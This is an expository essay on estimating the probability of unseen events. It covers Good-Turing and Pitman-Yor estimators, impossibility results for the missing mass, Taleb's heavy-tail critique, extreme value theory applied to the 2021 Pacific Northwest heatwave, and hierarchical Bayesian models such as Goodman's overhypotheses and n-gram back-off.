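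The match between Good-Turing and Pitman-Yor is weaker evidence than it looks, because d = 0.35 suits this particular log. Pitman-Yor would give 9/1001 with d = 0.2 and 21/1001 with d = 0.5. Eriksson estimates the discount d by dividing the number of species seen once by the total number seen, here 15/40, or 0.375. With that value and θ = 0, the Pitman-Yor rule equals the Good-Turing estimate exactly. *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman–Yor Process* (2026) also uses the Good-Turing estimate to help choose both parameters.

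Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014), in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics*, show mathematically why the two estimates are connected. If the population follows the Pitman-Yor model, the number of species seen once approaches d·k as the sample grows, so the estimates converge even though one uses the species seen once and the other uses all of them. Cerquetti (2019), in *Exact Good-Turing characterization of the two-parameter Poisson-Dirichlet superpopulation model*, proves that they match exactly for samples of any size if the number of species seen once is replaced by the number expected under the model in a sample with one more observation.

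For the swans, Good-Turing gives unseen colours a total probability of zero, which Cromwell's rule forbids. No colour appeared exactly once, so if any one swan is left out, its colour still appears among the others. The estimate is reasonable as a measurement, since the missing mass probably is small, but nobody should use it as a forecast. The Pitman-Yor rule avoids zero because of its prior, and nearly all of the 0.7% it gives for the swans comes from the choice of θ and d.

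The estimates differ more for longer forecasts. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find on a return trip. If the trip caught a single butterfly, the expected number of new species would be the missing mass. Good and his colleague Toulmin extended Turing's method to trips no longer than the first. For 100 more sightings on the ornithologist's coast, their formula gives about 1.45 new species. For much longer trips, Eriksson assumes that the rare species follow a power law and extrapolates using the estimated discount. By this method, another 9,000 sightings would add about 55 species, whereas De Morgan's rule predicts about two.

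### The same problem in text

Developers of text-compression programs faced this question in the 1980s. Many of these programs predict the next character and give probable characters short codes. The ideal code length for a character with probability *p* is the logarithm of 1/*p*, so a character with probability zero would need an infinitely long code. The programs therefore reserve some probability for an "escape" code, which signals that the next character is new in its context. In 1991 the computer scientists Ian Witten and Timothy Bell called the problem of deciding how much to reserve the *zero-frequency problem*.

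One early method used 1/(N + 1), which matches De Morgan's rule when nothing is known beforehand. Another, which language researchers call Witten-Bell smoothing, uses k/(N + k). For the bird log this gives 40/1040, or 3.8%. This estimate is higher than the Good-Turing estimate because it counts every discovery since the first day, when almost every bird was new. Witten and Bell also tested estimates based on characters seen only once.

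Early language models had the same difficulty with sequences of words, most of which never occur even in a large body of text, and many of these models used Good-Turing estimates. Kneser-Ney smoothing, from 1995, subtracts a fixed discount from each count, as the Pitman-Yor rule does, and distributes the freed probability among words according to how many different contexts each appears in. Later mathematical bounds on how often language models state falsehoods also use the share of items seen once.

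### Can anything beat Good-Turing?

The absolute error of the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, but no method can guarantee an estimate within a given percentage of the true value for every possible population. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the strongest argument for the wider Good-Turing method came from Orlitsky and Suresh in 2015, who showed that it always does nearly as well as an "oracle" with prior information about the true probabilities. That leaves some room for improvement, and the paper argues that nonparametric maximum likelihood does better.

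Lee and Böhme proved that the expected missing mass is a sum of terms with alternating signs, which depend on how many categories appear once, twice, three times and so on, plus a remainder that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. Good-Turing uses only the first term. Including the others nearly eliminates the systematic error, but in their tests this hardly changed the total error, because most of it comes from chance variation between samples.

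They then wrote a program that starts from one formula for the missing mass, makes random changes that preserve its expected value, and keeps the versions with the lowest estimated error for the sample. The main comparison used six kinds of population, each with 200 categories. When the sample had at least as many observations as there were categories, the new formulas beat Good-Turing in about 96% of runs. Their average squared error was roughly 80% as large, which makes a typical error about a tenth smaller. For 200 draws from 200 equally common categories, the typical error falls from about 3.4 percentage points to 3.0. The new formulas had a higher average squared error in only one case, a very uneven population with 100 draws, where it was 3% higher. Each search took about seven minutes, and a formula found for one kind of population could do badly on another.

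The probability of unseen categories is harder to estimate from a small sample. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example in which a language model answers the same question about oil producers 15 times. The answers fall into six groups, three of which contain only one answer, so Good-Turing gives 3/15, or 0.20. The true value, which the researchers chose for the example, is 0.21. The estimate is this close partly by luck, since a fourth such group would have raised it to 0.27. Their correction moves the estimate towards one half, and does so more strongly when more of the probability belongs to answers seen once. Here it gives 0.204. In their tests on artificial populations, the correction roughly matched plain Good-Turing for the missing mass and was more stable than the other methods they tried.

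### An upper limit instead of an estimate

Sometimes it is enough to know how common an unseen category could be. If black swans made up a share p of all swans, the probability of seeing 200 others in a row would be (1 − p)^200. This falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%, so such a run would be surprising if the share were larger. The *rule of three* is a simple formula for this limit: after N observations without an event, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/N.

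The rule covers one event chosen in advance. A limit that covers every species on a list at once has to be higher, and it grows with the length of the list. After 1,000 sightings it is 0.3% for a single species, 0.76% for a list of 100 and 1.2% for a list of 10,000. Painsky found a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the list, so it works even when nobody knows how many species there are. For 1,000 sightings it is about 0.78%, which is lower than the older limit for lists of more than about 125 species. He also shows that this limit can hardly be lowered without assumptions about the population, because some populations come very close to it.

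Painsky uses a New Zealand health report that covers 75 types of cancer. Among Māori women under 30, it recorded 58 new cases in one year, and 38 of the types did not appear. The older method gives an upper limit of 12.6% on the probability of each missing type, and Painsky's formula gives about 9%. Both limits are far too high to suggest that the missing types are unlikely in that group.

These limits apply to each unseen category separately, while Good-Turing estimates their total probability. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) points out that the same total can come from many extremely rare categories or from a single moderately common one. Together, the total and the limit give a minimum number of unseen categories. If the species missing from the log really make up 1.5% of the bird population, and no single one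 exceeds 0.78%, there must be at least two of them.

A model of the population can lower the limit further. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features* (2026) applies this idea to people affiliated with groups called *locali*, some of which are absent from the sample. Painsky's method gives an upper limit of 4.95% for the most common missing group, and the paper's three models all give lower limits. To get the limit below a chosen threshold, a researcher would have had to monitor about 30 more people with Painsky's method than with the models. This reduction in sampling depends on the models being right about groups that nobody in the sample belongs to.

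## When can data not tell how likely the unseen is?

If the species missing from the bird log really make up 1% of the birds on the coast, the Good-Turing estimate of 1.5% has an *absolute error* of half a percentage point. Its *relative error*, which compares the miss with the true value, is 50%:

relative error = |estimate / true value − 1|

The choice between absolute and relative error matters a great deal for small probabilities but hardly at all for large ones. If the true missing mass is one in a million, an estimate of one in 1,000 has an absolute error below 0.1 percentage points, but it is a thousand times too high, so an insurer who relied on it would charge a thousand times the fair premium.

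Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no estimator of the missing mass, the total probability of the categories absent from a sample, can guarantee a small relative error for every population, however large the sample. For any estimator, there is a population on which the relative error exceeds a fixed amount, with at least a fixed probability, at arbitrarily large sample sizes. The theorem extends a 2012 result by Ohannessian and a colleague, who showed that the Good-Turing estimator fails on some populations.

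### Two coasts with the same log

The proof constructs two populations that can produce the same sample but have different missing masses. Suppose half the birds on a coast are gulls of one species, a quarter are terns, an eighth are ducks and a sixteenth are plovers. Rarer groups make up the remaining sixteenth, each half as common as the one before. Every group after the gulls has two species, one three times as common as the other.

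The north and south coasts have the same shares of gulls, terns and ducks. On the north coast, however, a quarter of the plovers are ringed plovers and the rest are grey plovers, while on the south coast it is the other way round. Now suppose that a log of 52 sightings contains the gull, both terns, both ducks and the ringed plover, but no grey plovers and nothing rarer. The missing mass is then the grey plover's share plus the last sixteenth:

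- north coast: 3/64 + 4/64 = 7/64, or 10.9%
- south coast: 1/64 + 4/64 = 5/64, or 7.8%

The two values differ by a factor of 7/5. An estimator uses only the log, so it gives the same number for both coasts. The best compromise is 9.1%, which is a sixth too low for the north coast and a sixth too high for the south.

To show that such logs are not vanishingly rare, Mossel and Ohannessian generate the logs of both coasts together, making each pair of entries agree as often as the shares allow. The two logs are then identical, and contain exactly these species, with a probability of at least 2 in 10,000. The same bound holds further down the list because each later group is half as common as the one before, so we still expect 3.25 sightings of it in a log twice as long. With 6,656 sightings, the two missing masses are 0.085% and 0.061%, so the absolute gap is almost gone but the ratio is still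 7/5.

We can choose which species is more common in each group separately. So for any estimator, we can go through the groups in order and pick the arrangement on which it performs worse each time. This gives a single population on which the estimator keeps failing as the log grows, even if its designer knew that the population had this general form.

The failures in the proof are small and rare. An error of a sixth would turn 1.5% into 1.25% or 1.75%, and the guaranteed probability of failure is only about 1 in 10,000, which Mossel and Ohannessian did not seriously try to improve. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to distrust the estimate for the bird log. It does rule out a method that needs no assumptions and is sure to become accurate in relative terms as data accumulate.

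### Why heavy tails help

Both coasts have light tails, meaning the shares of the rarer species shrink very fast. On a simpler coast, where the species have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an average of about 1.4 species appear exactly once in the log, whether it holds a thousand sightings or a million. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore 0, 1, 2 or 3 divided by N, depending on chance. In about one log in five, no species appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero.

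In a heavy-tailed population the shares fall off more slowly, for example in proportion to 1/rank², and the number of species seen once keeps growing as the log gets longer. A count of 15 typically varies by about 4 from one log to another, a quarter of its size, while a count of 1,500 varies by about 39, less than 3%. Good-Turing therefore becomes accurate in relative terms whenever the expected number of species seen once grows without limit. This holds for all power laws, and for some populations whose tails are lighter than any power law's but heavier than those of the two coasts.

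Estimates can still be slow to improve. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) shows that for a power law, the relative error of Good-Turing shrinks in proportion to N^(−d/2), where N is the number of sightings and d corresponds to the Pitman-Yor discount. It also shows that no estimator can improve on this rate for all power laws. At d = 0.35, halving the error takes about fifty times as many sightings.

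Ayed and colleagues also give a simpler proof of the impossibility theorem, based on the prior that anyone using the Ewens rule assumes. With θ = 1, the posterior for the missing mass after 1,000 sightings has an average of 1/1001 and a standard deviation almost as large, whatever the log contains. After a million sightings both are about a thousand times smaller, so the standard deviation is still almost as large as the average.

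Good-Turing can look accurate even on light-tailed populations if we measure its absolute error. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) tests it on 100 categories, each 5% less common than the one before, and finds that it closely tracks the true missing mass. This is compatible with the theorem, because the absolute gap between the estimate and the true value can shrink almost to zero while their ratio stays away from 1.

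Heavy tails are not always necessary for estimating the probabilities of rare events. Mossel and Ohannessian conclude that they are both necessary and sufficient, but another of their theorems gives an exception. Suppose we know that each category's probability is a fixed fraction of the previous one's, and only the fraction is unknown. We can then estimate the fraction from the average rank of the observations and use it to calculate the missing mass, with a relative error that shrinks as we collect more observations. This requires knowing the shape of the distribution and the rank of every category in advance, and the ornithologist knows neither.

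### The chance of a new record

Mossel and Ohannessian prove a parallel theorem about the probability that the next value exceeds the largest so far. In the example of the two coasts, the unseen species were all those beyond a certain point on the list, so the missing mass was also the probability that the next species would fall beyond the observed range. The same argument works for continuous quantities, such as flood heights, with a smooth curve in place of the list.

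After 100 yearly floods, drawn independently from the same distribution, the probability that next year sets a record is 1/101, averaged over all the centuries that might have occurred. In one century out of ten, the highest flood is so low that the true probability of beating it next year is above 2.3%, and in another tenth of centuries it is so high that the probability is below 0.1%. Without an assumption about the tail, we can't reliably tell from the flood heights alone which kind of century we have had.

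### The turkey and the fourth quadrant

Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, written during the banking crisis, argues more broadly against estimating rare events from past data. In his best-known example, a farmer feeds a turkey for 1,000 days, and each meal adds to the statistical evidence that humans care about its welfare. On day 1,001 the farmer kills the turkey. Laplace's rule would have given a probability of 1001/1002 that the farmer would feed it again that day, so the forecast probability was highest just before the forecast failed. Taleb compares the turkey to a friend who bought a package of subprime loans on the grounds that thirty years of history showed the trade was safe.

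Taleb calls the underlying difficulty the *inverse problem*. We observe events but never the probability distribution that produced them, and many distributions fit the same events but extrapolate differently. The two coasts are a small, exact example. The problem is worse for rarer events because we have fewer observations for choosing between distributions, so the answer depends more on theory. In 2007 a financial economist said that markets had just gone through events that "would happen once in 10,000 years". Taleb points out that the economist could not have learned this frequency from experience and must have got it from a model.

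Rarer events also need longer records. According to Taleb, it takes about 3,000 days of data to estimate the frequency of an event that happens once in 1,000 days, and 15,000 days for one that happens once in 5,000. Even records this long can be too short for a reliable estimate. As the rule of three implies, about 5% of 3,000-day records contain no once-in-1,000-days event. Reducing the typical relative error to 10% takes about 100 events, which for a once-in-1,000-days event means about 274 years of daily data.

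Taleb also distinguishes domains by how much a single observation can affect the total. In *Mediocristan*, his name for thin-tailed domains, exceptions occur but have little effect. Adding the heaviest person on Earth to a sample of 1,000 people barely changes their combined weight. In *Extremistan*, where tails are heavy, one observation can exceed all the others combined, as Bill Gates's wealth would in a sample of 1,000 people.

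The two domains also differ in what to expect once a value is already large. A newborn girl in a rich country can expect to live about 79 years, a woman of 79 another 10, and a woman of 90 another 4.7, so the expected remainder shrinks with age. In Taleb's data, by contrast, financial losses worse than 5 units average about 8, those worse than 50 about 80, and those worse than 100 about 250. We therefore can't estimate even roughly how large a loss will be from knowing only that it will be large.

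He combines the two domains with two kinds of decision. Some depend only on whether something happens, while others also depend on its size.

| | Mediocristan | Extremistan |
|---|---|---|
| **Only whether it happens matters** | Statistics works very well | Some well-known problems, but few decisions are this simple |
| **Its size matters too** | Statistics works surprisingly well | The fourth quadrant: do not base decisions on statistical estimates |

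His main evidence for the warning in the last cell is that we measure tails poorly. The exponent of a power law, which he calls alpha, determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Across more than 40,000 estimates from economic data, the average error in alpha was greater than 1. Lowering alpha from 3 to 2 raises the probability that a loss exceeds 100 times the minimum from one in a million to one in 10,000, so an ordinary error in alpha can change the estimated probability a hundredfold.

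Taleb also places domains whose tails nobody understands in Extremistan, as a precaution. That is reasonable for decisions, but it means somebody must judge where a new data set belongs before the map is useful. A short record from Extremistan can easily look like one from Mediocristan, because most such records do not contain the rare event.

### When heavy tails help and when they hurt

Mossel and Ohannessian cite *The Black Swan* to support their view that rare events can be predicted only when tails are heavy, while Taleb thinks prediction fails when tails are heavy. These views are compatible because they concern different quantities.

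Suppose an insurer sorts 1,000 claims by cause. If many causes are rare, many will appear exactly once, and Good-Turing gives a usable probability that the next claim has a new cause. The calculation counts each claim once, whether it is for $100 or $100 million. Whether the next claim has a new cause is a yes-or-no question, so it lies outside the fourth quadrant of Taleb's map even if claim sizes have a heavy tail.

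The insurer also wants to know the average size of a claim, which is hard to estimate when tails are heavy because so much of the average depends on values that nobody has observed. Taleb associates the "80/20" rule, that a fifth of the cases make up four fifths of the total, with a power law whose exponent is 1.14. If claim sizes follow that law, about 43% of the true average comes from the largest one in 1,000 claims, and the insurer's records will contain about one claim of that size, or none. About 18% comes from the largest one in a million, which the records almost certainly lack.

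Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, measures how slowly averages settle when data follow a power law. It takes 543 observations from a one-sided power law with an exponent of 3 to get an average as stable as one from 30 observations of a bell curve. The 80/20 distribution requires more than a billion times as many observations as the bell curve.

Estimating the exponent first and calculating the average from it sometimes works better. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* does this for deaths in war and gets an average about 3.5 times the observed one, with the caution that this is only a general guideline. The exponent is the better starting point because all the large conflicts help to determine it, whereas a handful of them dominate the plain average. However, the method assumes a power law, and any error in the exponent carries over to the calculated average, so it improves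 on the plain average but does not solve the inverse problem.

The turkey can't predict day 1,001 from its first 1,000 meals because the farmer has different plans for that day, so the days are not independent draws from one source. Heavy tails are not the cause, since the daily ration may vary as little as human body weight does. Another thousand meals would only have made the turkey more confident in its forecast. A different kind of information, such as the fate of earlier turkeys on the farm or the date of Thanksgiving, could have warned it.

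### What the statisticians replied

*The American Statistician* published several responses to *The Black Swan* in August 2007, and the history of mathematics website MacTutor has extracts in *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan*. Robert Lund agreed that the extremes of a distribution often matter more than its average. But he questioned Taleb's story about casinos, in which the largest losses in Las Vegas had nothing to do with gambling, and one came from the kidnapping of an owner's daughter. Lund asked what exactly the model was for and what the data represented. These are good questions, because whether a model can leave out kidnapping depends on its use. Leaving it out doesn't make a model of roulette winnings wrong, but a casino that uses that model to decide how much cash to hold is making a mistake.

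The journal's editors, Peter Westfall and Joseph Hilbe, recommended the book but accused Taleb of the error he condemns, generalizing from a small and biased sample. They thought he had met a few statisticians who ignored outliers and concluded that all statisticians did. Aaron Brown, a friend of Taleb's, called him "maybe 20 percent wrong" and complained that he was ignorant of entire subfields of statistics.

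Taleb answered in the same issue that his criticism covers only a narrow but consequential set of cases. He praised the success of statistics with measurement errors, gambling and quantum mechanics, and in psychological experiments, where an outlier counts as just one observation. This substantial concession anticipates the map he published the following year. The statistician John Cook, who heard him speak on a conference panel in Denver in 2008, wrote in *Black swan talk* that his tone was far milder than in the book but his message was essentially the same.

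### Extrapolating beyond the largest value

Statistics has a subfield for events larger than any on record, called *extreme value theory*. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, start from the same point as Mossel and Ohannessian. Regions without data provide no information, so any guarantee about them needs an assumption. Extreme value theorists assume that a distribution's tail is regular enough to approach a standard shape at high values, much as averages of many observations approach a bell curve. Most familiar distributions meet this condition.

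The method uses only the observations above a high threshold u. For a new observation Y that exceeds u, the probability that it does so by more than x is approximately

P(Y − u > x given Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ is a scale in the units of the data, and ξ is the shape of the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and follows a power law. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), which falls off much faster. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at u − σ/ξ, and the probability of anything higher is zero.

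Suppose a river has risen above 5 metres 100 times, and σ is half a metre. We want the probability that the next flood above 5 metres also exceeds 8 metres:

| Shape ξ | Probability of exceeding 8 metres |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.9% |
| 0 | 0.25% |
| −0.2 | 0 (the ceiling is 7.5 metres) |

*Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives a formula for the uncertainty of the shape estimate. If the true shape is zero, 100 floods give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.1. The other two values in the table are only two standard errors away, so the data can't firmly rule out either. Extreme value theory helps by reducing the inverse problem to two unknown numbers, but the probability here still ranges from zero to about one in fifty.

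The threshold is also hard to choose, because one that is too high leaves few observations and one that is too low lets ordinary values distort the fit. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 methods for choosing it and suggest keeping at least about 20 observations. Even a sensible threshold can mislead, because some distributions approach the standard form very slowly. A bell curve, for example, has no ceiling and its shape parameter is zero in theory, but fits to samples from one usually give a negative value, which implies a ceiling that doesn't exist.

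The basic method also requires a *stationary* series, in which the probabilities stay the same over time. Engelke and colleagues likewise treat extreme new cases as draws from the same source as the training data, an assumption that fails in the turkey example. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses extreme value theory to predict how the risk of rare behaviour grows as people send a language model more queries. Its forecasts also assume that past queries represent future ones. The paper suggests updating the forecasts during use, which would make them less vulnerable to a change in what people ask.

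### The heatwave with probability zero

In June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America brought Portland, Oregon, to 46.7 °C, about 5 °C above its previous record. *Explaining the unexplainable* (Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier studies that had fitted a related formula, for yearly maxima, to temperatures from before 2021. The fits allowed for climate change, but both had a ceiling below the hottest temperatures observed in 2021, so they gave those temperatures a probability of zero.

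Other researchers reached very different conclusions. *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* fits the exceedance formula to Portland's temperatures, finds a heavy tail, and estimates that such heat returns every 300 to 1,000 years. McKinnon and Simpson (2022), in *How Unexpected Was the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave?*, used climate model simulations, in which comparable departures from normal occur about once in 100,000 years. The studies cover different places and use different definitions, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but a range from a few centuries to never still shows how much the choice of model can matter.

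Part of the problem may have been that the source of the data had changed, as it did for the turkey. When one of the earlier teams added the 2021 temperatures to its data, the formula no longer fitted well at many weather stations, which suggested that the new temperatures came from a different distribution.

Zhang and colleagues blame much of the failure on how the earlier studies used the station data. One analysed each station separately, and the other averaged a whole region into a single series. Their model is fitted to data from 438 stations together, covering 1950 to 2020, and accounts for one heatwave affecting many stations at once. It also includes greenhouse gases, drought and the El Niño cycle. Its central estimate of the ceiling is above the 2021 high at more than 96% of stations. A higher ceiling makes such temperatures possible, but not necessarily likely. The model used no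 data from 2021, but the researchers already knew that year's temperatures when they designed it.

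## How do models with several levels of generality expect things they have not seen?

Zhang and colleagues fitted one heatwave model to 438 weather stations, so the record at one place could affect the forecast for another. A *hierarchical model* goes further by estimating both how individual groups behave, such as stations or swan populations, and how such groups behave in general. The general estimate then provides a forecast for a group with few observations or none.

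The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this kind of reasoning in 1955, using bags of marbles as an example. We empty several bags and find that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. Then we draw one black marble from a new bag. We could normally infer little about a bag from one marble, but here we can conclude that the rest are probably black too, because every earlier bag was uniform in colour. Goodman called the belief that each bag is uniform in colour an *overhypothesis*, meaning a belief about groups in general that shapes what we expect of a new group.

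An overhypothesis can cover a colour that none of the earlier bags contained. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, imagine drawing a green marble from a new bag when every earlier bag was all black or all white. Someone who has learned that each bag is uniform in colour will predict more green marbles. The narrower belief that each bag is either all black or all white also fitted the earlier bags, but someone who holds it will have no idea what comes after the green marble.

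### The marble model

Kemp and colleagues turned Goodman's bags into a statistical model. From the most general level to the most particular, it contains:

1. A prior for a and b, which the modeller fixes in advance. It treats every overall mix of colours as equally likely and gives a an average of 1.
2. The *concentration* a and the *overall proportions* b, which describe bags in general. The proportions b are the shares of each colour across the whole stack. The concentration a is small if each bag is nearly uniform, and large if each bag has roughly the same mix as the stack.
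3. The mix of colours in each bag, which follows a Dirichlet prior set by a and b.
4. The marbles drawn from each bag.

Given a and b, the probability that the next marble from a bag has colour c is

(a·b_c + n_c) / (a + n)

where n is the number of marbles already drawn from that bag and n_c is the number of those with colour c. This is the earlier rule with pseudo-counts, which here add up to a and follow the proportions b. The difference is that the model learns them from the other bags, so nobody has to choose them.

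The model can learn a from draws. Suppose that half the marbles in the stack are black, and that we draw two marbles from each of 20 bags and find that each pair has the same colour. The formula gives each match a probability of (a/2 + 1)/(a + 1), which is 95% if a is 0.1 and 55% if a is 10. The probability of 20 matches is then 39% if a is 0.1 and about 1 in 184,000 if a is 10. By Bayes' theorem, the draws multiply the odds in favour of the smaller value by more than 70,000.

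Kemp and colleagues tested the model on two stacks of 20 bags each. One stack had ten all-white and ten all-black bags. The other had only mixed bags, in which about a quarter of the marbles were black on average. They then gave the model one black marble from a new bag. After the uniform bags, it estimated that 99% of the marbles in the new bag were black, which is what the formula gives when a is about 0.02. After the mixed bags, it estimated that the new bag probably held more white marbles than black.

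They also tried a one-level model, which keeps a and b at their initial averages of 1 and 0.5. It gives (0.5 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 75%, after either stack. The 20 earlier bags don't affect the result because the model can't carry information from one bag to another.

### One tribesman and eight toys

The two stacks represent a question that the psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues asked people in 1983. Participants imagined exploring a Pacific island and meeting one member of the Barratos tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They estimated that nearly all Barratos were brown-skinned but that far fewer were obese. Many explained that members of a tribe share a skin colour but differ in weight.

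In the simulation, the uniform bags stand for skin colour in 20 earlier tribes. The mixed bags stand for obesity, with rates between 10% and 40%. Like the participants, the hierarchical model predicts the skin colour of the rest of the tribe from one tribesman, but predicts that most of them are obese only after many more. For example, if a is 10 and b is 25% for obesity, the formula gives a probability of obesity of 32% after one obese tribesman, 42% after three and 75% after twenty. The one-level model gives 75% for both traits after a single tribesman, which is too low for skin colour and too high for obesity.

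This match shows that an overhypothesis is enough to produce such judgments. It doesn't show how the participants acquired theirs, since Kemp and colleagues gave the model the 20 earlier tribes, while the participants relied on what they already believed about people.

An experiment with small children comes closer to showing the learning itself. Over eight weeks, the psychologist Linda Smith and her colleagues taught 17-month-olds the names of four kinds of object, using two examples of each. Objects with the same name had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour. The children then saw an object of an unfamiliar kind and chose which of three others belonged with it. They picked the one with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a repeat of the experiment, compared with 33% for guessing. Children of that age don't normally do this without training. Given the same eight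 objects, the model also gives the shape match the highest probability.

The model does not fully explain the experiment's results. Other children who had the same training but never heard the names did not extend the rule to unfamiliar kinds. According to the model, names should make no difference as long as the children know which objects belong together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that these children may not have realised which objects belonged together, but they also say that the model may need to give language a special role.

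### Swans on a river nobody has visited

We can apply the marble formula to swans by treating each population as a bag. Suppose experience with many kinds of bird has led us to a = 0.1 and b_black = 0.1. Across all populations, one bird in ten is black, but each population is nearly uniform, so two birds from the same population are either both black or both not black about 98% of the time. We hold both numbers fixed to keep the arithmetic simple, though the full model would adjust them a little with every new bird.

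For the next European swan, after 200 white ones, the probability of black is

(0.1 × 0.1 + 0) / (0.1 + 200) = 0.01/200.1, or about 1 in 20,000

For the first swan in a population that nobody has visited, n is zero and the formula reduces to b_black, which is 1 in 10. If that swan is white, the probability that the next one is black falls to 0.01/1.1, or 1 in 110. If it is black, the probability that the next one is black rises to 1.01/1.1, or 92%.

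The figure of 1 in 10 comes entirely from general knowledge about birds. The 200 European swans affect it only through whatever they contributed to the estimates of a and b. Laplace's rule, which puts all swans in one group, gives 1 in 202 everywhere, about a hundred times higher than the hierarchical figure for Europe and about twenty times lower than the one for the unvisited river.

The value of a determines how much a few birds can tell us about their population:

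| Probability that the next swan is black | a = 0.1 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, after 200 white swans | 1 in 20,010 | 1 in 210 |
| New population, no swans seen | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| New population, after one white swan | 1 in 110 | 1 in 11 |

Seeing one white swan lowers the probability of a black swan by a factor of eleven if populations are uniform, but hardly changes it if they are mixed. The calculation does not determine whether the swans on a particular river count as a new population or as part of the European one.

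### Falling back on shorter contexts

Language models used the same mechanism before neural networks became standard. An *n-gram model* predicts each word from the few words before it. When a sequence is missing from the training text, the model can use a shorter context, a method called *back-off*. If the text has no examples of what follows "glimpsed a", the model can use what follows "a". If that doesn't help, it can use how common each word is overall.

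Teh (2006), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Language Model Based On Pitman-Yor Processes*, built these steps into a hierarchy. Each context is like a bag of words, and the prediction from the next shorter context takes the place of the overall proportions b. With the Pitman-Yor discount d set to zero, the probability of a word w after a context that has occurred n times, n_w of them followed by w, is

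(a × P(w after the shorter context) + n_w) / (a + n)

Suppose "heron" has a probability of 1 in 5,000 after "a". The phrase "saw a" occurs 50 times in the training text and is never followed by "heron". If the parameter *a* is 10, the probability of "heron" after "saw a" is 1 in 30,000. The probability after "glimpsed a", which never occurs in the text, is still 1 in 5,000. As with the swans, a word can be more probable in a context the model has never seen than in a familiar one where the word has not appeared.

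Teh used a positive discount because word frequencies have heavy tails. After training on about 14 million words of news reports, the model predicted new text better than standard Kneser-Ney smoothing and about as well as an improved version of it.

Teh also showed that standard Kneser-Ney smoothing approximates this hierarchical model. It sets the novelty weight θ to zero and, in the shorter context, counts a word only once for each longer context it appears in, however often it appears there. "Aires" may be frequent in a newspaper, but it nearly always follows "Buenos", so it gets little probability after other words. Kneser and Ney designed their method without this justification, and the hierarchy helps to explain why it worked well.

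### A tree that can grow new branches

In the marble model and the n-gram model, the modeller decides in advance how to arrange the groups. *The Nested Chinese Restaurant Process and Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Topic Hierarchies* (Blei, Griffiths and Jordan, 2007) describes a model that infers the arrangement from data.

The name comes from a story about a restaurant with infinitely many tables, where each new customer picks a table by the Ewens rule, with tables in place of species. In the nested version, every table has a card that names another restaurant. Each evening, a tourist picks a table, then goes the next evening to the restaurant on its card, and this continues forever. The tourists' routes form a tree, and a new tourist can leave the known routes at any depth.

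In the bird log, the first evening's table could represent a bird's family, the second its genus and the third its species. With a novelty weight of 1 at each level, the probability that the next bird after 1,000 sightings belongs to a new family is 1/1001. But if it belongs to a genus logged only four times, the probability that it is a new species of that genus is 1/5. A single urn for all species gives one probability of novelty for the whole coast, so it can't make this distinction.

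Blei and colleagues applied the process to 536 abstracts from a computer science journal, and the program arranged them into a tree of 25 topics without any labels or keywords. Each topic has its own distribution over words, and each abstract follows one route through the tree. Common words such as "the" and "of" collected at the root, with the main areas of computer science below it and narrower subjects below those. A later abstract on an unfamiliar subject could start a new branch under the area it belongs to, whereas earlier methods used one fixed tree for all future documents.

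### Learning the general before the particular

A hierarchical model can learn what bags are like in general before it has learned much about individual bags. Researchers call this the *blessing of abstraction*.

The tutorial *Hierarchical models* demonstrates this with a learner who draws one marble from each of up to twelve bags. Every bag contains two red marbles for every blue one, but the learner doesn't know that. The error in the learner's estimate of the ratio falls faster for bags in general than for the first bag. The estimate for the first bag also keeps improving, even though the learner draws no more marbles from it, because the learner is learning about bags in general. If all the marbles come from one bag instead, the learner quickly learns that bag's ratio but little about the other bags.

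Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, attribute the effect to pooling. Every setting provides evidence about the general pattern, so the combined sample is larger than the sample from any single setting. Once learned, the pattern rules out many hypotheses about a new setting, which makes learning there faster.

How we spread observations across bags therefore matters. Kemp and colleagues gave their model 64 marbles from uniform bags, half of them black. The model most strongly predicted that bags in general are uniform when the marbles came in pairs from 32 bags. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, its predictions were confident for those bags but uncertain for others. With one marble from each of 64 bags, it learned nothing about how uniform bags are, because a single marble can't show whether a bag is mixed. An ornithologist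 who wants to know whether swan populations are uniform in colour would likewise learn more from two swans in each of many places than from hundreds in one.

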